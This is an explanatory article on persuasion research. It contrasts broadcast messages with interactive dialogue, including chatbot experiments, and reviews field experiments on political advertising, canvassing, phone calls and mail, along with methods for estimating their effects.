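# Interactive dialogue and broadcast messaging in persuasion research

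## One-way and two-way persuasion, and how effects are measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do by communicating with them. Researchers in psychology, political science, medicine and marketing commonly divide it into two forms. A one-way, or broadcast, message, such as an advertisement, letter, essay or recorded phone call, stays the same whatever the receiver says. In a dialogue, each side's next turn can depend on what the other has just said. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, cite several studies in which extended conversations were especially persuasive. The reason for this advantage is harder to establish, because a conversation differs from a one-way message in many ways at once.

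### A leaflet, a scripted call and a doorstep talk

A campaign group that wants a town to vote for a small tax to fund a new bus line can send every household the same leaflet. It can also hire callers to read from a script. If a voter objects that she drives everywhere, a caller who must keep to the script reads the next line, about air quality, just as he would have if she had agreed. Although they take turns speaking, nothing she says changes what she hears, so the call works much like a leaflet read aloud.

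A canvasser, a campaign worker who goes door to door, can instead respond to the same objection by asking the resident where she drives. If she says she takes her father to the hospital twice a week, the canvasser can tell her that the new line would stop there.

The canvasser and the caller differ in responsiveness, the degree to which a persuader's next turn depends on what the other person said. A script with one prepared answer for drivers and another for people who dislike taxes is more responsive than the call but less responsive than the doorstep talk. Software can also be responsive. Chen and colleagues print a chat in which a participant opposed lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, arguing that benefits should go to people who had met the legal requirements. The chatbot answered that many of these students have no legal route open to them while they are still at school.

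### How the contrast arose

The belief that talk succeeds where mass media fail owes much to Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist who ran a research bureau at Columbia University. *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023) traces it to his studies of educational radio in the late 1930s. The programmes mostly reached people who were already educated, while the listeners the broadcasters hoped to teach chose lighter programmes. Lazarsfeld advised the educators to organise their audiences town by town and hold guided discussions around the broadcasts.

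In 1940 Lazarsfeld's team followed the presidential campaign in Erie County, Ohio. The archived data, *Erie County Study, 1940* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 1984), cover four groups of about 600 people. Interviewers went back to three of the groups once and to the fourth every month from May to November. The resulting book, *The People's Choice* (1944), reported that few voters changed their minds and that the media very rarely converted anyone. Its last chapter, which Pooley calls speculative, ranked face-to-face influence above the media.

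That chapter also proposed the two-step flow of communication. Ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, who follow the news more closely than others in their community, and then by word of mouth to everyone else. Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955) with a study of Decatur, Illinois, and stressed the small circles of family and friends around each audience member. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed successive tests of the hypothesis and judged it largely supported, though considerably refined.

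Joseph Klapper, who worked at the same bureau, reported in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957) that reinforcement of existing opinions was about ten times as common as conversion among the Erie County respondents. He argued that the media usually work through other influences, such as people's existing beliefs, the messages they notice and remember, and the groups they belong to. Most of these influences discourage change, though Klapper allowed that they are sometimes absent or favour it. He reviewed the research at length in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). Papacharissi's *Uses and Gratifications* summarises that book as finding minor effects through a complicated process, while leaving room for indirect and long-term effects. Klapper (1963) again held that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover". Researchers now use the term "minimal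 effects" for the finding that campaigns and mass media rarely change many people's choices.

The Erie County findings are observational, because interviewers recorded what voters did without randomly assigning them to hear a speech or talk with a neighbour. A voter who stayed loyal to her party all summer counts as reinforced whether or not any broadcast helped keep her loyal. She would also count as reinforced if two campaigns had pushed her equally hard in opposite directions.

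The personal influence studied in the 1940s also differed from a canvasser's visit. It came from people the voter knew, and Klapper observed that people tend to belong to groups whose opinions they share, so much everyday talk reinforced opinion too. The bureau's results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a stranger starts a conversation to persuade someone. Gitlin's broader objection, in *Media Sociology*, is that researchers in the tradition looked at how audiences resist particular messages and lost sight of the media's power to define what counts as politically real or legitimate. Klapper's claim was narrower on this point than its reputation suggests, since he had confined it to the short-term effects that campaigns aim at.

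### Receiving a message and accepting it

In a 1992 book on public opinion, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. He tied the first step to how much attention a person pays to politics, and the second to whether the message fits the values she already holds. A leaflet thrown away unread fails at the first step. A driver who hears the case for a bus line but isn't convinced has received the message without accepting it.

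Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, to explain why a strong result in a survey can shrink outside it. In their first experiment, paid participants either watched a three-minute video of a teacher or chatted with a chatbot, and each treatment raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. The researchers then advertised a chat on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73 typed at least two statements to the chatbot, so it had little or no chance to persuade the rest.

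Dialogue could make a message more persuasive in two ways. People may pay closer attention when someone is waiting for their answer, and a persuader who hears an objection can try to address it. An experiment that measures only the final change in opinion cannot separate these two effects.

### Random assignment and percentage points

To measure a message's effect, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have thought without it. Nobody can observe that directly, and random assignment is the closest substitute. For example, a computer randomly assigns half the voters on a list to receive the message and the other half to a control group that does not receive it. Because the two halves differ only by chance, a later difference larger than chance would produce was caused by the message.

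The persuasive effect is the difference in average attitude or behaviour between the treatment and control groups, usually in percentage points. If 47% of the treatment group and 44% of the control group support a bus tax, the effect is three points. This is a net figure, so it could mean that three people in every hundred came over to the campaign's side, or that five did while two who would have supported the tax turned against it.

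Many studies instead report movement on an answer scale, which does not convert neatly into a change in the percentage of supporters. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot moved an index of three policy questions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. Someone who shifts from strong to mild opposition raises that average but does not change the percentage of supporters.

### People whom the campaign never reaches

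A campaign can assign a voter to a visit, but it cannot make her open the door. Experimenters therefore separate two quantities. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect over everyone assigned to be contacted, whether or not the canvasser found them. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, describes it as the effect of giving someone the opportunity to receive the treatment. The contact rate is the share of people assigned to contact who are actually reached. From these a researcher can work out the effect among those reached:

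**effect among those reached = intention-to-treat effect ÷ contact rate**

The numbers in this example are invented. The campaign for the bus line randomly selects 5,000 of 10,000 voters and sends canvassers to their homes. Of those 5,000, 1,500 answer the door, a contact rate of 30%. Afterwards, all 10,000 voters answer a survey.

| Support for the bus tax (invented figures) | People who answer the door (30%) | People who do not (70%) | Whole group |
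| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control group, no visits | 51% | 41% | 44.0% |
| Group assigned to a visit | 55% | 41% | 45.2% |

The intention-to-treat effect is 45.2 minus 44.0, or 1.2 points. Dividing by the contact rate of 0.30 gives 4 points among those reached. Counting voters gives the same result. The 1.2-point effect among 5,000 voters is 60 additional supporters, all of them among the 1,500 who spoke to a canvasser, and 60 is 4% of 1,500.

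In a real study, researchers can't see the control group's first two figures, because nobody knocked on those doors. Using only the second row to compare the people who talked with the people who did not would overstate the effect. The gap is 14 points (55% against 41%), but 10 of those points existed before any canvassing, because people in this town who answer the door like buses more. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* warns against this comparison because people who miss a treatment are unlikely to be a random subset of those who should have had it.

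The division is valid only if assignment affects nobody except the people who are reached, a condition statisticians call the exclusion restriction. Suppose the canvassers leave a leaflet wherever nobody answers, and the leaflet raises support by half a point among those households. The intention-to-treat effect rises to 1.55 points, and the formula gives about 5.2, wrongly attributing the leaflet's effect to the conversation. Neighbours who talk to each other can bias the estimate in a similar way. The simple version of the formula also requires a control group that receives no visits.

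Even when these conditions hold, the 4-point estimate applies only to the sort of people who open the door. How the other 70% would have responded to a conversation is unknown. The 4-point estimate is the right one for judging how a conversation affects the people who have it, but a campaign deciding how to spend its money needs the 1.2-point estimate.

### Placebo conversations and active controls

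Low contact rates also make experiments expensive. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, describe a canvass that moves the people it reaches by 5 points but reaches only 20% of them. The difference between the full treatment and control groups is then 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher needs about 80,000 completed surveys, against 3,200 if canvassers could reach everyone. The required sample is proportional to 1/A², where A is the contact rate, so halving the contact rate quadruples the sample.

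A placebo conversation avoids much of this problem. Canvassers also visit the control group but talk about an unrelated subject, which was recycling in the study by Broockman and colleagues. Field experimenters usually cite David Nickerson's *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments* (2005) for this design. The placebo visits show who in the control group would have answered the door, which fills in the missing cell of the bus example and lets the researcher compare the people who answered in each group. The required number of voters is now proportional to 1/A instead of 1/A². At a contact rate of 20%, canvassers need to visit 16,000 voters, and researchers need to survey only the 3,200 who answer.

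Broockman and colleagues count a person as reached once she has opened the door and identified herself, before the canvasser raises either the persuasive or the placebo topic, because some people who would stay for a conversation about recycling will end one about abortion. The design also requires that the placebo not affect the opinion under study, and that the same kinds of people drop out of both groups before the final survey. If the persuasive visit annoys opponents so much that they refuse the survey, the treated group will look more favorable to the cause than it is. A survey before the visits helps researchers detect such losses. When Broockman and colleagues ran the full design on a real canvass about abortion, they found no persuasive effect, and their estimate was precise enough to make this result informative.

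Comparing a persuasive conversation with a placebo conversation shows whether it has an effect, but not whether it works better than a one-way message or which part of it caused the effect. To answer those questions, researchers need an active control, a comparison group that gets the same contact or the same arguments without the feature being tested. Chen and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing the chatbot with the teacher's video. The video moved the index by 0.349 and the chatbot by 0.363, a difference well within chance. But the video was a man telling his own story aloud, while the chatbot made typed arguments, so the similar results don't show how much the chatbot gained from being able to reply. A closer control would put the chatbot's arguments into a static message, the term in AI experiments for text that participants read without replying.

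The same difficulty affects the campaign for the bus line. If its canvassers win more votes per person reached than its leaflets, the reason may be that they responded to people's objections. The reason may also be that a doorstep talk lasts longer than a glance at a leaflet, that it is harder to ignore, or that people who agree to talk are easier to persuade.

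## What a single one-way message does

Researchers have measured the effect of one-way messages most thoroughly for political advertisements. The average advertisement moves viewers slightly towards the side that paid for it, and supporters and opponents move by similar amounts. Kalla and Broockman similarly concluded from 49 field experiments that campaign contact rarely changes many votes in US general elections.

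### Fifty-nine tests in one election year

Many theories hold that persuasion depends on who says what to whom, and when. If so, a small average effect could hide strong effects on some people and opposite effects on others. Comparing separate studies can't easily show whether this happens, because each uses its own message, sample and questions, and any of these may explain a difference in results.

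Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated an experiment in 29 weeks between March 2016 and the November election. Each week, the polling firm YouGov supplied a sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, about 34,000 people in all. A computer assigned each person to watch one or two current advertisements about the presidential candidates or, in the control group, a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote.

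Across 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, the average advertisement moved the rating of its target by 0.049 points in the direction its maker wanted. The same average would result if about one viewer in twenty moved one step along the scale and the rest did not move. Vote intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even with this many people.

Coppock and colleagues found no reliable difference in effect between attack and promotional advertisements, between advertisements from candidates and those from outside groups, or between viewers in battleground states and viewers elsewhere. Democrats and Republicans also responded alike on average. Democrats responded more strongly to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans did not respond more strongly to their own side's advertisements.

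Each weekly sample was small and could have missed real differences, so the researchers also estimated how much the true effects vary between experiments. The standard deviation was 0.07 points for candidate ratings and 2 percentage points for vote intention. An advertisement is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on ratings, but a large effect on vote intention is more plausible, because an advertisement two standard deviations above the average would add almost five percentage points.

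The weekly results also show how a misleading literature can grow. Only four of the favourability results were individually statistically significant, and three of those went against the ad's sponsor. The *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives the study's largest positive estimate as 0.432 points, nearly nine times the average. Anyone who saw only the four significant results might have concluded that advertising has large effects but usually harms its sponsor.

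### The campaigns' own tests

A larger collection of experiments gives a more precise estimate of effects on votes. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments by Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for political campaigns. The experiments covered 617 videos from 51 campaigns and had about half a million respondents. The archive includes every Swayable test of a candidate video from the 2018 and 2020 elections, so neither the campaigns nor the researchers could leave out the failures.

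Respondents watched a campaign video or a public service announcement on a subject such as smoking, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The effects below are in points on a 0-to-100 scale. The results were similar when Hewitt and colleagues converted the answers into a simple vote for or against.

| Elections | Average effect of one advertisement on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
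| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, mostly congressional and state races | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The first standard deviation is the corrected figure from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The presidential estimate is close to the 0.7 points that Coppock and colleagues found four years earlier, but it is based on about 300,000 respondents and is clearly above zero. The spread is also much narrower than the 2016 experiments could establish. An advertisement one standard deviation better than average is roughly 50% more persuasive, but its effect is still small.

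Hewitt and colleagues then tried to predict which advertisements would do best. Their assistants coded each video for tone, emotion, type of speaker, use of facts and other features that scholars or campaign consultants consider important. Only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a consistent and statistically significant result. "Pushy" advertisements raised favourability more in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not reliably win more votes, and the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy.

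All the videos supported Democrats, and the respondents were recruited online. In the 2018 data, people who watched the placebo skipped questions more often than people who watched a campaign video, so the 2.3-point average is less reliable than the two later averages.

### Six weeks without political advertisements

Both sets of survey experiments measure the effect of an extra advertisement on people who have already seen many, so they can't establish the effect of a whole campaign's advertising. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) examined that question by taking the advertisements away. For the six weeks before the 2020 US election, Meta replaced every political advertisement in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with commercial or other non-political ones. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925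 Instagram users, who knew that researchers might alter their feeds but not that the study concerned advertising.

Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing these ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, trust in the election, turnout, donations or opinions of Donald Trump. For opinions of Trump, the estimates were precise enough to rule out a change of more than 0.024 standard deviations.

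The result for votes is less conclusive. Allcott and colleagues counted a vote for the participant's own party as 1, a vote for the other side as −1 and anything else as 0. Seeing all the Facebook advertisements rather than none raised this score by 0.020 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.042). So the advertisements may have gained a party anywhere from no votes to about four net votes for every hundred of its supporters on Facebook.

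Only 26% of the presidential advertisements in the control group tried to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's advertisements, and undecided voters saw fewer advertisements than people who had made up their minds. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what this advertising did late in a polarized election, but weaker evidence about how far a one-way message can move someone who disagrees with it. It also covers only people who agreed to take part.

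In an earlier field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran ordinary digital advertisements, which received more than 1.1 million impressions, and compared the vote across precincts. They too found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

### Parallel updating

Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, extends the pattern from candidates to policy. Drawing on 23 randomized experiments by EGAP's count, Coppock argues for parallel updating, meaning that people whose views start far apart move in the same direction, by about the same amount, when they receive the same information.

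Suppose half the voters in the bus-line town ride the bus and half drive, and a random sample of each group receives the leaflet. The invented figures below compare a case of parallel updating with one in which the leaflet wins over riders and repels drivers.

| Support for the bus tax (invented figures) | Riders | Drivers | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No leaflet | 70% | 20% | 45% | 50 points |
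| Leaflet, parallel updating | 73% | 23% | 48% | 50 points |
| Leaflet, drivers move away | 79% | 17% | 48% | 62 points |

The average effect is three points in both cases. Under parallel updating, the leaflet raises support for the tax among drivers too, though 77% of them still oppose it. The two groups remain as divided as before, so an observer could easily conclude that the drivers ignored the leaflet.

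One of the experiments, which Coppock (2019) describes in a draft of the book, used a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul that argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. Coppock and his co-authors randomly assigned people to read the article or nothing, first among about 1,000 Americans from an online labour market and then among policy professionals such as congressional staff and journalists. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. Without the article, Democrats and Republicans differed by just over one point in the online sample and by about two and a half points among the professionals. The article moved readers from both parties, in both samples, between half a point and a full point towards the flat tax.

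Coppock estimates that the materials in his book, such as opinion articles, video advertisements and summaries of research, typically shift opinion by around five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. This is several times the effect of a presidential advertisement on vote intention, probably because people hold firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about tax schedules.

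Coppock accepts that a large enough experiment will find real differences between groups, with one moving three points and another five, but he considers them politically unimportant. He claims more firmly that information does not move groups in opposite directions.

### The backfire effect

A backfire effect is a shift away from the position that a message or correction argues for. The drivers in the last row of the table show one. Several theories of political reasoning predict it, on the assumption that people who dislike a claim will think up arguments against it and become more convinced of their original view. The earliest report of a backfire effect that Coppock cites is the observational Erie County study of 1940.

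The modern version of the idea comes from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Participants read mock news articles that contained a misleading political claim, with or without a correction. In some cases the correction strengthened the false belief among people whose politics that belief suited. In the best-known example, conservatives who read that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it had.

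Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the same reaction on dozens of politically divisive issues, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that no correction produced it. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020) and judged that the effect was not robust. They also criticised the measurements, since an unreliable question can make opinions appear to change when they have not.

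Nyhan reassessed his own finding in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021). He argued that journalists and other researchers had greatly overstated it, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He argued that false beliefs survive for years because the benefit of a correction fades and politicians and media outlets keep repeating the original claim. Coppock goes a little further and calls the backfire response "rare to nonexistent", since the book's experiments found no instance of it.

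Two findings from the older view still hold. Corrections and arguments often fail to produce lasting change, though that is different from pushing people the other way. A message can also damage its source. Coppock's draft illustrates this with an imaginary holiday dinner at which an uncle argues for a wall on the Mexican border. His progressive relative leaves liking the uncle far less and the wall slightly less, but a little more willing to spend money on other border security. Coppock attributes her turn against the wall to a group cue, meaning she judges the policy by the kind of people who favour it. Coppock's thesis covers only the information in a message, so it is consistent with an unwelcome messenger doing harm.

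### Why the effects are small

Decay is the best tested of the reasons usually given. Coppock reports that between a third and a half of a message's immediate effect remains ten days after people read or watch it, so a three-point gain in a survey would shrink to between 1 and 1.5 points. There is little evidence about later weeks. Coppock, Green and Porter also cite earlier work, including a field experiment on televised advertisements, in which the effects faded quickly.

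Divided attention can't explain why the survey effects are small, because the participants did watch. In the 2016 experiments, 91% to 96% of people assigned to a campaign advertisement later reported having seen one. Inattention probably does help explain why effects are even smaller outside surveys, where people leave the room or look at their phones. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an advertisement's effect in the field is about a hundredth of its effect in a survey, or roughly 0.015 points instead of 1.5. That ratio reflects decay and every other difference between watching in a survey and watching at home, as well as inattention.

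Brief exposure may explain the small effects, but none of these experiments isolated it, because none compared a short message with a longer version of the same argument. Coppock and colleagues found that an additional advertisement worked about as well in states already saturated with advertising as elsewhere. If each advertisement adds the same small amount, a long campaign could have a substantial total effect. The Facebook experiment offers little support for this, since removing an average of 132 advertisements per person changed almost nothing. However, it mostly tested advertisements aimed at people who already agreed.

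Competing messages may also explain the small effects, because two campaigns that persuade equally well would cancel each other out. Allcott and colleagues tested this by checking whether people who would have seen mainly Democratic advertisements moved towards Trump once those disappeared, compared with people who would have seen mainly Republican ones. They found no sign of such a shift. Cancellation is unlikely to be the main reason for the small effects in the survey experiments, because people answered within minutes of watching.

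Voters may also already know most of the information in an advertisement. Broockman and Kalla raise this possibility in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* as an alternative to the view that voters stay loyal to their party whatever they hear. The Swayable results are consistent with it, because effects were largest in the lower-profile races of 2018 and smallest in the presidential race. In 2018, placebo viewers were also more likely than ad viewers to answer "no opinion", probably because they did not know the candidates. But the elections differed in other ways, and voters' prior knowledge was not randomly assigned.

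The last reason is that an advertisement can't answer a viewer's own objection, a limitation that dialogue is supposed to remove. None of the advertising experiments tested how much this matters, because viewers couldn't reply in any of them.

### Small effects in close elections

A campaign can benefit from winning very few people per thousand if it reaches millions cheaply. Hewitt and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that television advertising costs about $200 per net vote. At that price, a Senate campaign that spends $5 million gains 25,000 net votes. In a state where two million people vote, a candidate who would otherwise lose by one percentage point is 20,000 votes behind, so the advertising could reverse the result. An opponent who spends as much will cancel most of this gain, and then neither campaign can safely stop advertising.

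Differences between advertisements matter for the same reason. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, a $5 million campaign that tests several advertisements and broadcasts the best one gains about 15,200 more votes than a campaign that does no testing. A $1 million campaign gains only about 1,600 more, because it has less money for testing and reaches fewer people with the winner. The simulations suggest that a campaign should spend more than a tenth of its media budget on testing. They assume that effects shrink in proportion between the survey and the field, so an advertisement that is 50% more effective than another in the survey is also 50% more effective in the field. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of that assumption, and people could also forget an advertisement that does well in the first five minutes sooner than others.

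Online advertising has a wider range of possible returns. The Facebook advertisements cost about $25 per thousand impressions, and Allcott and colleagues could rule out only returns above 30 net votes per $1,000. They compare this with an estimate of about six for television.

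## Door-to-door visits, phone calls, mail and robocalls

Campaigns also visit and phone voters, and those who answer can reply. If the chance to reply made a message much more persuasive, visits and live calls should outperform letters and recorded calls. Visits do raise turnout by more than most one-way contact does, but in US general elections neither visits nor calls reliably change which candidate people choose.

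Raising turnout is a different task from persuasion, which requires changing which side people choose. A turnout campaign usually contacts people who already favour its side, or already think they ought to vote, and encourages them to vote.

### Turnout in New Haven

In *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, Gerber and Green (2000) randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to combinations of visits, letters and phone calls, or to no contact, shortly before the November 1998 election. The messages urged people to vote without favouring a party. Visits raised turnout substantially, letters raised it slightly and calls did not raise it at all. In their overview *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, Gerber and Green describe early studies such as this one as the start of modern field experimentation in political science.

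Mann and Haenschen (2024), in *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analysis of Voter Mobilization Tactics by Electoral Salience*, estimate that the New Haven visits had an effect of 8.4 percentage points among people reached (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 13.5). Their estimate for the calls is −1.9 points (−6.6 to 2.8), and EGAP's *Getting Out the Vote* concludes that the phone banks had no effect or did harm. The use of professional callers later became important in explaining why the calls failed.

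### Average effects by channel

In 2013, Green, McGrath and Aronow pooled 71 canvassing experiments and found that visits raised turnout by an average of 2.5 percentage points among people reached. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* cites this average and finds smaller effects in Europe, which differences in turnout levels do not explain.

Mann and Haenschen compared channels in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* by reanalysing 240 US experiments that Green and Gerber collected for the 2019 edition of their book *Get Out the Vote*. The table gives effects on turnout in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A social-pressure letter reminds recipients that their voting record is public, and some versions list who in the household voted last time.

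| Channel | Experiments | Effect among people reached | Effect on everyone assigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door-to-door visit | 56 | 3.96 (2.76 to 5.17) | 0.79, if canvassers reach 20% |
| Volunteer phone call | 32 | 2.80 (1.75 to 3.86) | 0.28, if callers reach 10% |
| Paid phone call | 22 | 0.93 (0.54 to 1.33) | 0.09, if callers reach 10% |
| Robocall (recorded message) | 7 | unknown | 0.37 (0.00 to 0.74) |
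| Social-pressure letter | 20 | unknown | 2.13 (1.48 to 2.78) |
| Other letter or leaflet by post | 85 | unknown | 0.36 (0.24 to 0.48) |
| Text message to a stranger | 10 | unknown | 0.45 (0.27 to 0.64) |

The average for visits is higher than the 2013 figure, probably in part because the two analyses weight small experiments differently.

The first row shows how the two effect columns are related. Suppose a campaign assigns a million voters to a visit and its canvassers reach 200,000 of them. At the average rate it gains 7,920 votes, or 0.792 percentage points across everyone assigned, which is the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing by the contact rate of 0.20 gives 3.96 points among the people who talked to a canvasser.

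The social-pressure letter has the largest average effect across everyone assigned to a contact method. Mann and Haenschen calculate that canvassers would have to reach 45% of assigned voters to match it in a national general election and 53% in other elections, but they usually reach 25% to 30%. Paid callers could not match the letter even if everybody answered the phone.

Letters can raise turnout without any interaction, which complicates the idea that contact works because it is interactive. Mann and Haenschen list a turnout gain of 5.2 percentage points for social-pressure letters in Michigan's 2006 primary, against 1.8 for an ordinary letter. Recipients presumably voted because they expected other people to find out if they did not. A canvasser may create some of the same pressure just by being at the door, regardless of the conversation.

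The experiments can't measure the effect of letters among people reached, because nobody observes who reads them. Sending an ordinary letter has an effect of 0.36 points. If only one household in ten read it, the effect among readers would be 3.6 points, nearly as much as a visit, but if every household read it, a visit would be eleven times as effective.

Robocalls raised turnout by more per person dialled than paid live calls would at a 10% contact rate. But the robocall average comes from only seven experiments, its confidence interval touches zero, and nobody knows how many people listened to the recording.

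All these effects shrink when an election attracts more attention. In general elections with US House seats at stake, the effect of a visit falls from 4.58 to 3.05 points and that of a paid call from 1.66 to 0.74. Mann and Haenschen suggest that this happens because people who stay home even in major elections are harder to mobilize and because other groups are already contacting the same voters.

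The evidence is also more limited than the total of 240 experiments suggests. Only 40 took place in presidential years, and campaigns often keep their results private. Many of the telephone experiments were run when people were more likely to answer unknown callers. According to a source cited by Mann and Haenschen, professional phone centres reached 36% of the people they called in 1997 and 6% in 2018.

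### Hurried and unhurried calls

Comparing volunteer and paid callers gives a better clue about the effect of conversation, since both use the telephone. *Partisan Mobilization Using Volunteer Phone Banks and Door Hangers* (Nickerson, 2005) found that volunteers' calls raised turnout by 3.2 points in Michigan's 2002 election for governor, while printed cards hung on doorknobs raised it by 1.2. One explanation is that voters respond to a caller who believes in the cause.

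Nickerson (2007), in *Quality Is Job One*, proposed that the quality of a call matters, rather than whether the caller is paid. He examined the calls' pace and interactivity, their timing, and their message. He tested the idea during the 2002 congressional elections by running professional and volunteer phone banks at the same time, in an experiment with more than 100,000 people. The professionals used an interactive script and spoke at a pace that was easy to follow, with short pauses.

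In the data that Mann and Haenschen compiled, the professionals' calls raised turnout by 3.2 points (1.8 to 4.6) and the volunteers' calls by 0.5 (−0.7 to 1.7), the reverse of the usual ranking. So a paid caller who speaks slowly and waits for an answer can do better than a volunteer. A campaign can easily lose this advantage, because phone banks that push to reach more people tend to make worse calls.

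*Get-Out-the-Vote Phone Calls*, by Ha and Karlan, comes closer to isolating the effect of the script. In the week before the November 2004 election, they randomly assigned registered voters in North Carolina and Missouri to receive a live call with a standard appeal to vote, an interactive version, or an interactive version that also asked them to mobilise neighbours. The interactive call raised turnout more than the standard one. Adding the request about neighbours made the call about as weak as the standard one, which suggests that a call needs a single clear purpose as well as some interaction.

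This is weak evidence that responsiveness helps. The statistical significance was borderline, and Mann and Haenschen put the average effect of the experiment at 0.8 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.0. The three calls also differed in length, so the interactive script may have worked because it kept people on the phone longer. Nickerson's comparison has a similar problem, because the professionals spoke more slowly as well as more interactively. Both experiments measured turnout, so neither shows whether a more responsive call would win over an opponent.

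### Forty-nine experiments on vote choice

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. The campaigns used visits, phone calls, letters, leaflets, television, radio and online advertisements. In the earlier studies, contact in the last two months before a general election moved vote choice by 0.13 percentage points (−0.29 to 0.55). By their calculation, this is about one voter persuaded per 800 contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. They conclude that the best estimate of the effect is zero.

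Before Kalla and Broockman's studies, researchers knew little about how personal contact affects vote choice. Eight earlier studies of visits and calls found an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, which is consistent with anything from modest harm to a small benefit. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. Most of these used placebo conversations, and together the new studies increased the statistical information about personal contact in general elections more than tenfold.

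The table shows the average effects on vote choice, in percentage points. The first row includes the new studies, and the others cover only the earlier ones.

| Setting | Average effect (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| General election, visits and calls in the last two months | 0.58 (−0.50 to 1.66) |
| General election, mail, advertisements and leaflets in the last two months | 0.28 (−0.27 to 0.83) |
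| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 (−0.20 to 4.45) |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 (−2.52 to 1.35) |
| Primary elections | 4.51 (−1.40 to 10.42) |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 (1.44 to 5.03) |

The evidence for minimal effects therefore comes from visits and calls as well as one-way messages. These studies detected no advantage for visits and calls over mail and advertising, and even the upper end of the interval for visits and calls is under two points.

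To explain the result for visits, Kalla and Broockman argue that voters have already heard the main arguments by the last weeks of a general election, and that most of them decide based on the candidate's party. Inattention can't explain the result, because a canvasser had spoken to each voter face to face. In Zaller's terms, the voters received the message but did not accept it. Fatigue from earlier visits can't explain it either, since most of the voters had received no other persuasive visit.

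Phone calls can raise turnout without detectably persuading voters. Volunteer calls raised turnout in Nickerson's Michigan study, but the two estimates of persuasion by phone that Kalla and Broockman include from it are −4.2 and −1.6 points, both too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### The exceptions

Kalla and Broockman identify two circumstances in which campaign contact appears to change votes in a general election. One is when campaigns contact voters early and researchers measure the effect immediately. In late August 2016, Working America's canvassers raised support for the Democratic candidate in Ohio's Senate race by 5.9 points. By election day the gain had vanished (−0.2 points), and the programme had no effect when canvassers repeated it in the autumn (−0.8 points).

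The effects of one-way messages also faded. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, gained him 5.4 points at first, but the gain had disappeared by a later survey. Letters in state legislative races gained 3 points, which also faded. The effects of visits thus lasted no longer than those of advertisements, although four studies are too few to establish a difference.

The other exception arises when a candidate takes an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign spends heavily on finding persuadable voters. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it, then sent them letters explaining that the incumbent Republican senator did not consistently share their view. The letters moved these voters 3.9 points against him. In North Carolina in 2016, an organisation's canvassers left flyers about the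 Republican governor's support for a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters appeared to move towards his opponent and white voters away, so the organisation dropped many white voters from its lists.

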